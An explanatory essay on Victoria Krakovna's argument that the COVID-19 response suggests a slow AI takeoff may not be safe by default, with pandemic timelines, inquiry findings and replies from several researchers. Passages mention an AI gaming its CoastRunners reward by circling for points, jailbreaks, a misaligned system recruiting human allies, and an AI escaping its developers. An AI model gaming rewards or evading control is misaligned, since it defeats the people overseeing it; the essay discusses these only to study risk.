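# Victoria Krakovna's COVID-19 argument about slow AI takeoff

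## Takeoff speed, and how governments met the pandemic

Victoria Krakovna is an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), she asked what the world's handling of COVID-19 suggests about how well it might handle advanced AI that arrives gradually.

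Researchers use "takeoff" for the transition from AI with limited economic effect to AI that transforms the world, and they have long disagreed about how sudden it would be. Krakovna's post uses a definition from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which measures takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without first doubling over such a four-year period.

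A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even China grew by only about 10% a year in its fastest decades. So a "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with the alternative, in which output doubles in a year without much build-up. Christiano also gave a version with longer intervals, in which an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) comes before the first two-year doubling (about 41% a year).

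Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, though he was not confident. He expected that before anyone built general AI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, someone would build a slightly worse version that would already change the world. Scott Alexander, who summarised the later debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, put Christiano's odds of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

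Many people found the idea of a slow takeoff reassuring because weaker systems would go wrong first, in smaller ways, and developers and governments could learn from the failures. Warning signs would appear while there was still time to act, and enough people would see them to agree that the problem was real. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to drop its safety rules. In a slow takeoff, developers can patch a jailbreak in the next version of the model, but in a fast one they might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

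In Krakovna's summary, Christiano argued that slow takeoff brings different problems, including large-scale coordination. He did not conclude that it would be easier to manage. If many companies and states have powerful systems at the same time, no single developer can ensure a good outcome by being careful. The disruption also starts earlier, because weaker systems change the economy before general AI exists.

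Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already argued against expecting people to act on warning signs. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people's fear of looking foolish in a group, and argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky expects no event before the arrival of general AI to make reacting acceptable in the same way. People can still choose to act or wait, and an extract from the essay in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017)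 describes waiting as "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

### Warnings, and the first three months of 2020

Governments had several chances to learn about new viruses before COVID-19. A senior figure at the Wellcome Trust, a London foundation that funds medical research, described them in an account published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the public investigation into Britain's response. The SARS epidemic of 2003 lasted six months, killed 774 people and cost around $40 billion. People with SARS seldom passed it on without symptoms, so isolating the visibly ill was enough to stop it. Bird flu struck Vietnam the next year and killed roughly 60% of the people who caught it, but it never got much beyond 100 cases. The Wellcome author also listed Nipah, MERS and Zika, and called these outbreaks "the warnings for what would inevitably come".

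Doctors in Wuhan, the capital of China's Hubei province, noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in December 2019. Most of the dates that follow come from *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) and *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021).

- 22 January 2020: SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, holds a precautionary meeting, of which the Inquiry has published an extract as *Minutes of the Precautionary SAGE meeting regarding Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)*.
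- 23–24 January: China locks down Hubei. Reported cases there peak about two weeks later.
- 30 January: the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency.
- 22–23 February: Italy locks down towns in the north and closes universities there.
- 5 March: Italy closes all its schools. England has its first COVID-19 death.
- 9 March: Italy locks down the whole country, with 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths.
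- 11 March: the WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic.
- 13 March: Britain now tells people with symptoms to stay at home, and tests them only if they need hospital care.
- 16 March: Britain advises social distancing, and quarantine for whole households.
- 22 March: the mayor of London complains in a letter that people are ignoring the advice or find it unclear, as the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts.
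- 23 March: the prime minister, Boris Johnson, orders a lockdown in a broadcast that 27 million people watch.

Thirty days passed between the lockdown of Hubei and the first local lockdowns in Italy. Britain had sixty before its own.

### Early and late responders

Some governments used the time. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korean officials met test manufacturers in late January and approved a first commercial kit in early February, before the country's first large outbreak. New Zealand moved later but locked down in late March, before it had recorded a death. By the end of 2020 Taiwan had counted 7 deaths, New Zealand 25 and South Korea about 900. Britain and Italy had each counted more than 70,000, and the United States around 350,000.

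Testing shows the difference. In the United States, faulty kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held up testing for much of February. Britain had a reliable test in January, about as early as any country. But it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and had halted widespread community testing by March, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which reported on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). Policymakers then had little data on how far the virus had spread.

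*Early centralized isolation strategy for all confirmed cases of COVID-19* compares countries by how many times their case counts doubled. Taiwan had the fewest doublings and the United States had the most, with 14, enough to multiply a case count by more than 16,000.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to good government. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and people in Taiwan remembered SARS well. Italy had the first big outbreak in Europe, so it got less warning than Britain. Early action also did not guarantee a good result later, since a government still had to use the time it gained. India locked down on 24 March with 434 confirmed cases and no deaths, a far earlier stage than Italy's, and Pellis and colleagues thought this might have improved its chances of initial containment. India still suffered an enormous wave in 2021.

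### What a week of delay costs

If nobody intervenes and infections double every *T* days, waiting *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/*T*). With a doubling time of three days, a one-week delay multiplies infections by about 5, and a three-week delay multiplies them by 2^7, or 128.

Three days is a realistic doubling time. Pellis and colleagues fitted growth curves to confirmed cases across Europe before strong measures took hold, and found an average doubling time of just under three days, with countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3. Most early papers had put it at five to seven days. Over three weeks, infections multiply by 8 if they double every seven days and by 128 if they double every three, so a planner who relied on the seven-day estimate would have underestimated the growth by a factor of 16.

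Governments also had to wait to see whether a measure had worked. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and, in Britain, about five more to reach hospital. Pellis and colleagues estimated that the effect of a new restriction typically stayed invisible for at least nine days, in which time cases could grow eightfold. In Britain, daily confirmed cases kept climbing at the old rate for nine days after the advice of 13 March and rose about eightfold. A government that tried a mild measure first and waited for the data could therefore see cases double three more times before it could judge the result.

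Public discussion at the time focused on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1, but R alone does not determine how fast an epidemic grows. With an R of 2.2, cases could double every 7.4 days, or in less than half that time if people pass the virus on sooner after catching it. R is also a poor guide to how hard an outbreak is to stop. If R is 4 and people infect others only after symptoms begin, isolating the sick can be enough, as it was with SARS. Governments may have to quarantine people who feel well when R is only 2, if most transmission happens before symptoms.

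### What the inquiries found

The main international review came from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, co-chaired it. In May 2021 the Panel concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. After the declaration, most governments waited to see what would happen, and the Panel called February 2020 a lost month.

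Baroness Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Inquiry, used the same phrase four years later. Her first report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), found that the country lacked resilience and was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. British plans had dealt mainly with influenza. Her *Module 2 Report* (November 2025), on decision-making, said that all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, and that they relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was ready. Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, in February 2020, and work slowed over the school half-term holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

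According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that true case numbers were several times higher than earlier estimates. The Inquiry found that a mandatory lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%.

That number came from Knock and colleagues. They built a model of transmission in England's seven health service regions, fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, and then reran it with different lockdown dates. Locking down a week earlier reduced the first-wave death toll from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later raised it to 132,800. On the central estimates, the later lockdown would have added more than three times as many deaths as the earlier one would have prevented.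 The researchers added that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures also came sooner.

The Inquiry's wording went further than this. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry in February 2026 of passing off speculative modelling as settled fact. The Office for Statistics Regulation made a narrower complaint in its letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, which objected to the claim that modelling had "established" the figure. The regulator had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite, but he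 kept the conclusion about timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

The point about the voluntary measures is more important, because it means that the 23,000 fewer deaths can't be credited to compulsion alone. The figure still stands, with its wide margin of error, as an estimate of the effect of starting the whole package a week earlier. A separate simulation, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also started both sets of measures a week earlier. It gave 34,000 fewer deaths and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The two estimates of deaths avoided differ considerably, but both are large.

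Another objection concerns the harm that restrictions can do. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argued in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that British presentations of the statistics tended to overplay the risk from COVID-19 and underplay the risks of the response. If they are right, early restrictions did more harm than the death counts suggest. Hallett said that lockdowns left lasting scars and that the Inquiry does not advocate them. But she argued that introducing the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

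The governments' record that autumn is harder to excuse, and criticism of it depends much less on a disputed model. Scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic, and governments now had better data and far more tests. England still had only weak restrictions until its second national lockdown on 5 November. Ministers in Wales received advice on 5 October to tighten the rules and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The more contagious Alpha variant then spread from Kent while all four governments continued with plans to relax the rules for Christmas, and they changed course only when infections had reached critical levels. All four did not delay a planned reopening in good time until the Delta variant spread in spring 2021, when they already had a vaccine.

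## Krakovna's argument and the replies of 2020

Krakovna published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* on 31 May 2020, when much of Europe was just coming out of its first lockdowns. The post is short, and its argument runs roughly like this:

1. People expect a slow takeoff to be safer because institutions can learn from experience with weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem.
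2. The COVID-19 pandemic gave institutions the same three opportunities.
3. Most of the world's institutions did not take them.
4. Unless they improve, the institutions that face advanced AI will be about as competent as those that faced the pandemic.
5. So, unless institutions improve, nobody should expect a slow takeoff to go well by default.

Krakovna did not spell out step 4, but the conclusion needs it.

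### The three parallels

In her first parallel, Krakovna compared the weaker AI systems of a slow takeoff to earlier epidemics such as SARS, which never spread across the world as COVID-19 did. Health authorities learned useful lessons from SARS, but these did not carry over well to a virus with different properties. She thought methods that work on weaker AI systems could likewise fail on general AI if it differs from them in important ways.

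After Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, summarised Krakovna's point as one about "narrow" AI, she said she meant systems that become more and more general. This makes the worry a little stronger, since lessons could fail to carry over even between closely related cases, such as SARS and COVID-19, which are both caused by coronaviruses.

Krakovna wrote in the post that asymptomatic transmission and "higher virulence" set COVID-19 apart from earlier pathogens. The claim about virulence is wrong if she used the word in its usual sense of how badly a pathogen harms the people it infects. SARS killed nearly 10% of the roughly 8,100 people known to have had it, and bird flu killed a far larger share. In 2020, most estimates of the share of infected people killed by COVID-19 were around 1% or lower. Krakovna may have meant contagiousness, since she wrote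 in the comments that the virus was clearly much more contagious than seasonal flu.

If anything, the correction helps her argument. COVID-19 was hard to stop partly because it was milder than SARS. Many carriers felt well enough to work and travel, and a health service that had learned from SARS to look for visibly ill people would miss them. Similarly, a new AI problem could be harder to contain than earlier ones without looking worse in any single case.

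Krakovna's second parallel is about warning signs. Western governments had at least a month to watch the epidemic in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment and build up testing. Experts had also warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, yet most governments had not stocked up on medical supplies. Stockpiling masks is cheap, nearly everyone accepts that pandemics happen, and their consequences are easy to picture. Krakovna reasoned that governments that neglect even this precaution seem unlikely to do better with general AI, where the danger is less tangible and people understand it less well.

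Agreement about the virus also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling it "overblown" and "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to respond in time had to act before most others agreed, and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna saw the same pattern in arguments about AI, where people who want early action seem to be panicking and those who dismiss the risk pass for prudent sceptics. With AI, people can also keep deciding that each new ability was never real AI as the systems get more capable. She therefore expected Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no fire alarm to hold even in a slow takeoff.

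### How strong the conclusion is

Krakovna labelled the post "fairly speculative". Besides the conclusion in step 5, she wrote at the end that unless more competent institutions are in place by the time general AI arrives, she was not sure that a slow takeoff would be "much safer than fast takeoff". That is weaker than saying the two are equally dangerous. She also allowed that the upheaval of a slow takeoff might lead to more competent institutions replacing those that can't keep up, though it might instead break the old ones before anyone had built replacements. In the comments she called the pandemic response a minor update to her view of AI risk, and mildly surprising given what she already thought of institutions.

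The pandemic does not provide enough evidence for the comparison with fast takeoff. A poor response after a warning shows that warnings are not enough, but the response might have been even worse without one. We cannot observe how Britain would have fared with no notice from Wuhan or Italy, but in the model by Knock and colleagues, a lockdown one week later nearly triples England's first-wave deaths. So Britain, which used its sixty days badly, would probably have done worse with fewer.

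Let *p* be the chance that institutions make good use of the warning a slow takeoff gives, *g* the chance of a good outcome if they do, and *b* the chance of a good outcome if they don't. A slow takeoff then goes well with probability *pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If a fast takeoff gives no usable warning, it goes well with probability *b*, which is lower by *p*(*g* − *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 90% and *b* is 50%. Someone who put *p* at 60% before the pandemic would have given slow takeoff an advantage of 24 percentage points. If the pandemic lowered *p* to 20%, the advantage would fall to 8 points. So evidence of incompetence can make a slow takeoff "not much safer", but it can't by itself make it more dangerous than a fast one. A slow takeoff would be more dangerous only if it did some harm of its own that made *b* lower than it would be in a fast one.

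*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some reasons why people might respond poorly to a gradual danger from AI. People who have lived with AI for years without a catastrophe may come to dismiss concerns as alarmist, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to cut back on it. Gradual progress also has no obvious point at which to stop and check for danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed whether its collider could cause a catastrophe. Both cases involved a single project with one clear step to assess. Researchers who improve a system a little at a time may never hold such a review, even though small risks add up. Fifty steps that each carry a 1% chance of disaster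 together carry about a 40% chance.

The essay still concludes that slow takeoff is safer on the whole. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem before it becomes a catastrophe, and outsiders have more time to restrain a project that looks unsafe. But it says some of these benefits require "significant institutional and cultural competence (and/or luck)", a condition close to Krakovna's own.

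### Rohin Shah's three differences

Shah replied to Krakovna in the comments and summarized his reply in the Alignment Newsletter on 18 June 2020. He agreed that the world could have handled COVID-19 better. But he thought AI differed in three ways: its underlying problems would be less novel, institutions would have years to make decisions, and people could prevent misaligned systems from arising.

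Shah pointed out that the pandemic brought problems for which nobody had recent experience. In an earlier epidemic, a country short of masks could buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country needed them. With AI, he expected the effects of misalignment to change dramatically as systems grew more powerful, but its causes to stay much the same, so developers could study them in weaker systems.

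Raemon, a commenter who took Krakovna's side, found it surprising that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a pandemic. Shah said he was comparing COVID-19 with the situation about two years before the "point of no return", when people would already have seen a lot of advanced AI. He also said he meant only the causes of misalignment, and agreed that AI's effects on society would be newer than anything COVID-19 brought.

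Raemon then argued that novelty had little to do with what went wrong in 2020, and gave a list of failures:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and tests, got in the way of efforts to expand testing.
- Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment when it was already clear that they would have to within a month.
- Governments waited three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic showed that they had to act at once.
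- News media played down the risk and put concern about it down to racism.
- The WHO and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made misleading statements.

Some of these charges are disputable, but all of them concern problems that people understood. Shah accepted that the list counted against his point about novelty and edited his original comment to say so, but he kept his other two points. The concession matters because his optimism rested on AI's problems being familiar by the time they become dangerous, and institutions had just failed to handle familiar problems.

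Another commenter doubted that weaker systems would reveal all the important problems, and thought that people should expect disaster if they can only solve problems after encountering them. For example, an AI system might learn to value humans and then discover that the world is made of atoms, and it would then be unclear what its values apply to. Shah predicted that this would either turn out not to be a problem or show up in systems less general than people, since people have gone through such changes in understanding themselves.

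Shah thought that whether to expect disaster depended on what counts as meeting a problem. His example was an AI system meant to win a boat race in the video game CoastRunners. Its reward came from the score, so it could end up going in circles to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. If the problem is defined narrowly, as a fault of one training method on one level of one game, it teaches almost nothing about later systems. But if the problem is that AI systems sometimes do things that don't benefit people, researchers have already met the whole alignment problem. Shah did not know how to take the disagreement further. The lessons of SARS can also be stated narrowly or broadly. "Isolate people with symptoms" was too narrow for COVID-19, while "prepare for new respiratory viruses" would have been broad enough but gives a health ministry much less guidance.

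Shah argued that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected institutions to have several years to make decisions about AI. If infections double every three days, they double about twenty times in two months, which multiplies them by about a million. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense allows years, though AI systems themselves could improve much faster than world output grows.

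Shah weakened this considerably by adding that AI may never produce a specific crisis that makes governments hurry, and that if warning signs do lead to action, the action may not address the risk of extinction. Governments acted within two months in 2020 because people were dying. Without that pressure, most had not prepared well in the sixteen years since SARS.

The remaining difference Shah saw was that alignment research aims to stop anyone from deploying a powerful misaligned system, whereas nobody can stop every new disease from appearing, so governments have to limit the damage. Krakovna replied that people can prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by improving laboratory safety. Shah agreed that this would make pandemics less likely, but said current technology could not eliminate them. He argued that if alignment is about prevention,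 the fair comparison is with what governments did to prevent pandemics before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and he was not sure they had done especially badly, given what they knew.

This is a good objection to using February and March 2020 as evidence. It is weaker against Krakovna's example of the missing stockpiles, which governments could have built at any time without knowing which virus was coming.

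Shah and Raemon also disagreed about what kind of institution would be in charge of AI. Raemon thought a regulator, or a department inside a large company, might well behave as the FDA had, using the one tool it knew to justify its existence. He also expected several companies to have similar technology two years before the main transition, some of them as cautious as New Zealand and others lacking the political will to slow down. Shah said Raemon's description of the regulator did not match his own impression of people who work on AI governance, and that he was wary of any theory in which small groups of full-time specialists are hugely irrational by their own standards.

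Raemon's point about uneven caution is harder for Shah to answer than the one about regulators. Taiwan's early measures protected people in Taiwan regardless of what Britain did. But if a single misaligned system could endanger everyone, careful companies would gain much less from their caution, and the outcome would depend on the least careful developer or on whether anyone could restrain that developer.

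Shah also observed that countries had kept deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. A rough calculation for England supports this. If 80% of its 56 million people had caught the virus and 1% of those had died, the toll would have been about 450,000, compared with 48,600 in the first wave. Some of the difference came from people choosing to stay at home, not from institutions. By Shah's reasoning, people should expect institutions to prevent the worst effects of misaligned AI, though some pretty bad ones would still happen. Shah did not accept this argument and offered it only as a reply to people who list civilisation's failures and conclude that it will fail at alignment too.

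He did defend a weaker claim, that institutions work well enough to keep the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%. He reasoned that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. Even a 50% limit allows for a great deal of risk, so this hardly rebuts Krakovna's claim that a good outcome is not the default.

### Which kind of takeoff the pandemic resembles

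Matthew Barnett questioned whether the pandemic was comparable to a slow takeoff, in which AI systems get steadily better all over the world. He thought it looked more like a fast takeoff, in which a very powerful system appears after a long period when AI hardly mattered. The virus had similarly seemed to come from nowhere in early 2020.

Another commenter replied that there had been warnings before COVID-19. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all appeared in the previous two decades, and well-known people such as Bill Gates had warned of the danger. The commenter thought the comparison with fast takeoff would work best in a world that had never seen such an outbreak.

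Krakovna agreed with this reply but conceded some points to Barnett. She had begun the post with a "medium" takeoff in mind, one that lasts months, and only later decided that a slow takeoff was a better match. She now considered the response during 2020 most relevant to a medium takeoff, and the general state of readiness before 2020 most relevant to a slow one. She also accepted that AI would probably improve more gradually than epidemics get worse, which she counted as a reason for optimism, and said that she was not very confident in the analogy overall.

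This division undermines more of the original argument than Krakovna acknowledged. The failures to generalise from SARS and to build up stockpiles happened over years, so they still bear on a slow takeoff. The wasted month of warning bears on it only weakly, if at all. Her example of late agreement is weakened most, because people who misjudged a new virus for two or three months may still come to agree about a danger that builds up over a decade.

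Barnett had a separate reason to expect earlier agreement about AI. Establishing that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu took months of data analysis, most people could not see its effects around them, and many thought of it as a natural event that mainly threatened the old. He expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars, since AI would be doing much of the world's economic work before the most dramatic changes began.

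Krakovna agreed that people would notice the economic effects, but doubted that they would conclude that much more powerful systems were close. People are bad at reacting to exponential growth, as the pandemic had shown. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some owners would start to worry about general AI, and others would point out that their own robot was not trying to take over the world. She expected the share of people who take the risk seriously to rise steadily, with no broad consensus until late. The point about robots is persuasive, because people can easily mistake familiarity with a safe product for evidence about its successors. But it is an argument about how people judge technology, and the pandemic adds little support to it.

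### More pessimistic replies

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, thought Krakovna was too hopeful. He expected AI risk to become a political issue, which would make it easy for a dangerous AI system to find human "allies" who would help block an effective response. Improving institutions would then require large and effective reforms of democratic politics. He doubted there was an easy fix, because many people already work on political dysfunction and someone would have found and applied one by now. Krakovna was pessimistic on the condition that institutions did not improve, while Wei Dai said he was pessimistic without that condition. He had been so before the pandemic, which had mostly given him a more detailed picture of how institutions fail.

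Krakovna agreed that institutions are generally very hard to improve. She suggested that a slow takeoff might offer a new way to improve them, using AI that was powerful but not yet fully general, though she did not know how well this would work.

One commenter argued that a slow takeoff might be worse than a fast one. If the first powerful AI systems are aligned, a fast takeoff could give them a decisive lead before anyone builds an unaligned rival, but the same head start would be a smaller advantage in a slow takeoff. Alignment probably also takes extra effort or reduces performance, which gives an advantage to rivals who skip it. Institutions would then have to prevent unaligned systems, or quickly shut them down, until the aligned ones could pull ahead.

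Unlike the pandemic evidence, this is a reason to think that a slow takeoff itself causes harm. It depends on how much extra effort alignment requires and on whether the leading system in a fast takeoff would be aligned, neither of which anyone knew in 2020. If that system were not aligned, the same lead would go to a system that nobody could correct. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also points out that a benevolent AI system might not prevent others from building dangerous ones, for instance because it respects human independence. A slow takeoff would probably contain many such systems, and each new project would be another chance for something to go wrong. The essay still argues that people would probably be better off if benevolent systems came first, since those systems might at least bargain with the dangerous ones or defend people against them.

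## Late reactions and weak prevention: readings of the pandemic from 2020 to 2026

Two weeks after Krakovna's post, Sammy Martin published a more hopeful reading of the same events, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020). X-risks, or existential risks, are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Martin agreed that most Western European governments had prepared badly and responded slowly. But he thought that many people who saw the danger early, himself included, had underestimated how strongly governments and individuals would eventually react.

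He called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel, where the Latin means "we who are about to die don't want to". People react late but forcefully, acting once danger is near and easing off when it recedes. This reaction does not help with problems that require planning ahead.

Martin's best evidence comes from failed predictions about behaviour. On 19 March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect much if they copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later New Zealand, Germany and others had copied some of its features and suppressed their first waves. Martin also says that behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected.

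One of his other examples is weaker. On 1 March Wei Dai predicted that half the world, about 3.9 billion people, would be infected and 190 to 760 million would die, which implied a fatality rate of 5% to 20%. At a rate of 1%, the same number of infections would cause about 39 million deaths. Most of the error came from overestimating how deadly the virus was. Martin acknowledged that early severity estimates had been far too high, but this could not explain why people also misjudged which measures governments would adopt.

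He also looked at R, which was three or four when nobody took precautions. European lockdowns brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan reached 0.4. In the United States, where the response was poorly coordinated, R stayed close to 1 for months. Martin took up Scott Alexander's suggestion that the epidemic was behaving like a room with a thermostat. When cases rose, people stayed at home and officials tightened the rules, and when cases fell, both relaxed. This pushed R back towards 1, so people went on dying at a steady rate. Governments that planned even a little could do better, because their measures added to what frightened people were already doing.

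Whether a late reaction is enough depends on the danger. Martin thought the response of 2020 would have worked perfectly if R had started at 1.5 to 2, even though governments had been oblivious three weeks before, but would clearly have failed if R had started at 8. As a rough calculation, if a lockdown takes R from 3 to 0.7 and cuts transmission by the same proportion for any virus, it would take an R of 2 down to about 0.5. It would take an R of 8 down only to about 1.9, so the epidemic would keep growing.

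Martin imagined a slow takeoff that follows the same pattern over a couple of years. Warning signs get slightly worse every day, and most people ignore the small group raising the alarm. Smaller disasters happen, but nobody learns much from them, and governments announce that there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments restrict or ban AI development, either right before the crisis or when it is already too late. He concluded that a takeoff with a little warning might go a lot better than one with none, even if institutions seem likely to waste the warning. Krakovna had been unsure that a slow takeoff would be much safer.

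A commenter on the post feared that the strong reaction happened only because isolating yourself also protects you, so people could stay at home without caring about others or trusting their government. Restraint in AI may lack this incentive, because a company that stops training a powerful system gives up revenue, most of the safety benefit goes to other people, and a rival can carry on. Self-interest probably explains a good part of what happened in 2020, though not all of it, since many young people obeyed the lockdowns although the virus seldom endangered them. To that extent, Martin's optimism does not carry over to AI.

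Another commenter doubted that a last-minute ban on AI would hold for long. Developers keep finding algorithms that need less computing power for the same result, so restrictions introduced when AI is already close to a dangerous level might work for only a few years.

### Krakovna's review, and when the comparison applies

After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna added a review to *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She still endorsed the analogy and gave new examples of lessons that governments had failed to apply. Britain delayed its response to the Alpha variant before Christmas 2020, and both Canada and Britain introduced travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. Agreement on masks and airborne transmission had also come slowly, and many of the buildings she visited still put a lot of effort into disinfecting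 surfaces, which play little part in spreading the virus.

Krakovna also saw some reason for hope in the response to Omicron, which she believed was generally faster than the response to the original virus. Perhaps institutions get better at reacting to warning signs with practice, at least when the new signs resemble the old ones, and disasters with narrow AI could give them that practice. But her example of the travel bans weakens this hope, because governments imposed them quickly even though they were unlikely to work.

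Her review also covered gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. The disputed experiments make them deadlier or more contagious. Krakovna counted the pandemic as a warning about such work because COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory, and she knew of no significant new initiative to ban it.

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech (2022), in *Hinges and crises*, tried to say which dangers the pandemic can teach us about. They gave four conditions:

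- the crisis unfolds over weeks or years, not seconds or hours
- governments have some role in it
- people can see at least part of the risk
- the general public is involved in some way

A gradual takeoff could meet all four conditions if governments struggle to understand what is happening but can still act. The pandemic is a much poorer guide to a case where an AI system escapes from its developers and becomes vastly more capable within hours. The four conditions also fit the crisis months of 2020 better than the preceding years of preparation, which, on Krakovna's later account, matter most for a slow takeoff.

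Kulveit and Leech also pointed out that a crisis can make unthinkable policies possible. In 2020 Western countries closed their borders, ordered people to stay at home for long periods and made unconditional payments to large parts of the population. Taking advantage of such a moment depends on preparation, such as having a suitable proposal already drafted and experts ready to advise. That is a reason to draft AI policy years before governments want it, even if Martin is right that governments act only at the last moment.

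### Gain-of-function research as a test

Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, drew a harsher conclusion in 2022. Early in 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to make governments behave sensibly about biological risks. He saw this as practice for AI. If the world could not ban gain-of-function research even after a pandemic had killed millions, he argued, no warning shot would get it to coordinate on AI, which is much harder.

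Soares thought the biological case was easier because few researchers do the dangerous experiments, and governments often pay for them, so a government can stop many of them by withdrawing its money. No large industry depends on the results, whereas AI companies have enormous sums at stake. The argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI is also more abstract. Yet by 2022 he thought the people who had tried to improve biological policy had achieved next to nothing.

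He considered two ways to stay hopeful about governments. Perhaps AI will need only small interventions from them, though he found this hard to make sense of. Or perhaps the advisers who understand the risk are still too junior and will have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second idea, but thought anyone relying on it has to explain why sensible people would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

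Several people thought he had generalised too far from a single case. One listed occasions when governments did respond to a threat, sometimes before any disaster:

- Governments and companies repaired computer systems before the year 2000, when software that stored years as two digits might have failed.
- The United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, under a programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.
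- Astronomers track asteroids that could hit the Earth, with public money.

Others added that a government can do one hard thing well and an easier one badly. Someone who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic reported the opposite experience to Soares's, and came away thinking that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying.

A defender of Soares replied that AI is a much harder problem than any of those solved in these examples. On this view, anyone whose plan depends on governments needs evidence that governments can do better than they ever have, and the pandemic was probably the closest people will get to a test of that. The point about difficulty is fair for the three examples. The repairs before 2000 had a fixed deadline and a known solution, owners of faulty systems had every reason to pay for them, and nobody makes money from an asteroid strike.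 But the reply depends mostly on the claim that AI is exceptionally hard to control, and much less on the pandemic. If that claim is true, a successful ban on gain-of-function research would not have been very reassuring either.

Gain-of-function research also may not be the easier case in every respect. The field has few researchers and therefore a weak lobby, but most voters also have little reason to think about it. AI affects far more people directly, so politicians may feel more pressure to act, even if they also face much stronger opposition.

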